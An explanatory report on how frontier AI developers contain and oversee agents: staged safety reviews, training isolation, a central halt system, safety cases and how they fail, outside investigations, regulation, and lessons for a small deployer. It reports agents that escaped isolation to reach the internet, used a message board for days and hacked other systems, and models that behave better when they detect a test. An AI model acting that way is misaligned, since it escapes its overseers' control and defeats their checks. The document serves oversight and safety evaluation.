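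OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes new arrangements that divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to wider use.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating its models, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company had stopped giving its most capable models live internet access during training. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of isolation so that it can find the gaps first.

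Isolation helps much less once employees use a model for real work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal chat and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI depends more on alignment, automatic blocks and monitoring at that stage. Before then, OpenAI tests the model partly by replaying records of its staff's real programming work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers all internal uses that involve tools. According to eWeek, safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed in development.

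A new system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* can also stop any research job centrally. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. It works on the computers that run the model, so researchers don't have to build an off-switch into each experiment.

The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a flaw that gave it limited internet access, and it sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. A faster switch would have saved little of that time if people spent most of it working out what was happening. OpenAI's more important change may be that jobs now stop automatically when monitoring detects internet access.

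OpenAI kept training and evaluation of its most capable models paused until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. Its monitoring worked far better in September than in July, when agents used the message board for days. But the September incident happened after the July reforms had begun, so OpenAI's first fixes did not close every route to the internet.

### What a safety case is, and how it can fail

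A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. Unlike a list of controls, a safety case must show why the controls are enough.

For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that no single fault can cost more than 750,000 euros before someone stops the agent. Three smaller claims support it:

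| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can pay only through the gateway | Testers tried every other route to the bank |
| The gateway limits payments to 250,000 euros an hour | Testers submitted payments above the limit |
| Staff can notice a fault and stop the agent within three hours | The company rehearsed it with a planted fault |

If the agent finds another route to the bank, the second and third claims can remain true while the conclusion is false. Similarly, OpenAI ran a test on the assumption that agents could not reach one another, but they could do so through a shared service that nobody had designed to keep them apart.

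A safety case can also count the same protection twice. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100 and fail independently, only one in a million gets past all three. But if one dangerous action in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all three share, about 1,000 times as many get through. Three monitors built on the same model could easily have such a weakness.

The evidence for a safety case may be poor. Faked records would undermine a claim based on logs, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in deployment. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify the oversight. The people who write a safety case also usually want the project to continue, so someone else should try to refute it. Its owner should withdraw it when the model or its tools change.

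*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases and support outside reviewers. Anthropic's 2025 policy included an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes to require structured safety documentation before any frontier training by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. But OpenAI cannot yet produce full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

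### What outside investigators may see and publish

The companies' own accounts need checking, and METR's July investigation shows how much an outsider can check. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI twice provided more data after they pointed out gaps, and the added data considerably improved the report.

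But OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, and METR could not examine whether the safeguards had worked, how far the damage went or whether the planned repairs would help. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though METR reports that it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions. The restricted scope seems a bigger weakness than the redactions because it left out the questions that matter most for preventing a repeat.

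One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants broader investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess the planned fixes. METR accepts that these could take weeks or months.

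Redactions were a more serious problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so an outsider with access can correct a company's account even when the public can't see all the evidence.

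Such work also depends on employees who feel free to answer questions. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

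Nobody outside the company can settle the dispute from these statements. A company may need to protect sensitive information even from a trusted evaluator. But the three fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. The communications could have that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect the company and its staff.

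OpenAI has since begun a pilot that places researchers from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for talking to employees, resolving disputes and publishing results. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

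### What governments are adding

Regulators, unlike invited outside researchers, can investigate a company without its consent. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026 cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, under rules separate from those for high-risk systems.

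Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the law would be weakest at the stage where OpenAI trusts its models least. California is instead suing OpenAI over the July attack.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. They have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what the auditors must check. Hiring early is useful if the auditors use the time to learn how the companies work.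 But the companies choose and presumably pay the auditors, so the standards should specify who sees an unfavourable report.

### What an ordinary deployer can copy

The invoice company can adopt many of the developers' practices on a smaller scale, but some require control over the model:

| Practice | Can the invoice company do it? |
|---|---|
| Review before each wider use | Yes, before the agent gets a new team, tool or type of payment |
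| Testing without live internet access | Yes, with a fake bank and fake suppliers |
| Turning each incident into a test | Yes, if it keeps the original inputs |
| A timed halt | Mostly: its gateway can block actions, but only whoever runs the model can stop its output |
| Monitoring whole sequences of actions | Partly: it can see what the agent does, but perhaps not its full reasoning |
| A safety case | Partly: it can test its own controls but needs the developer's evidence about the model |
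| Retraining a model that misbehaves | No |

Both commercial and technical constraints limit how much of an agent's reasoning outsiders can see. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 direct excerpts of an agent's reasoning, to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. A small customer probably can't expect more, but it can ask the seller which incidents the model has been involved in, how soon the seller will report new ones, and whether an outsider has tested the version it is buying.

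The company could also copy OpenAI's rule that work stops if the halt system fails. If the gateway breaks down for a day, about 500 payments have to wait. At a late-payment cost of 10% a year, a day's delay on one million euros costs about 275 euros. That is small compared with the risk of letting the agent pay without a working limit.
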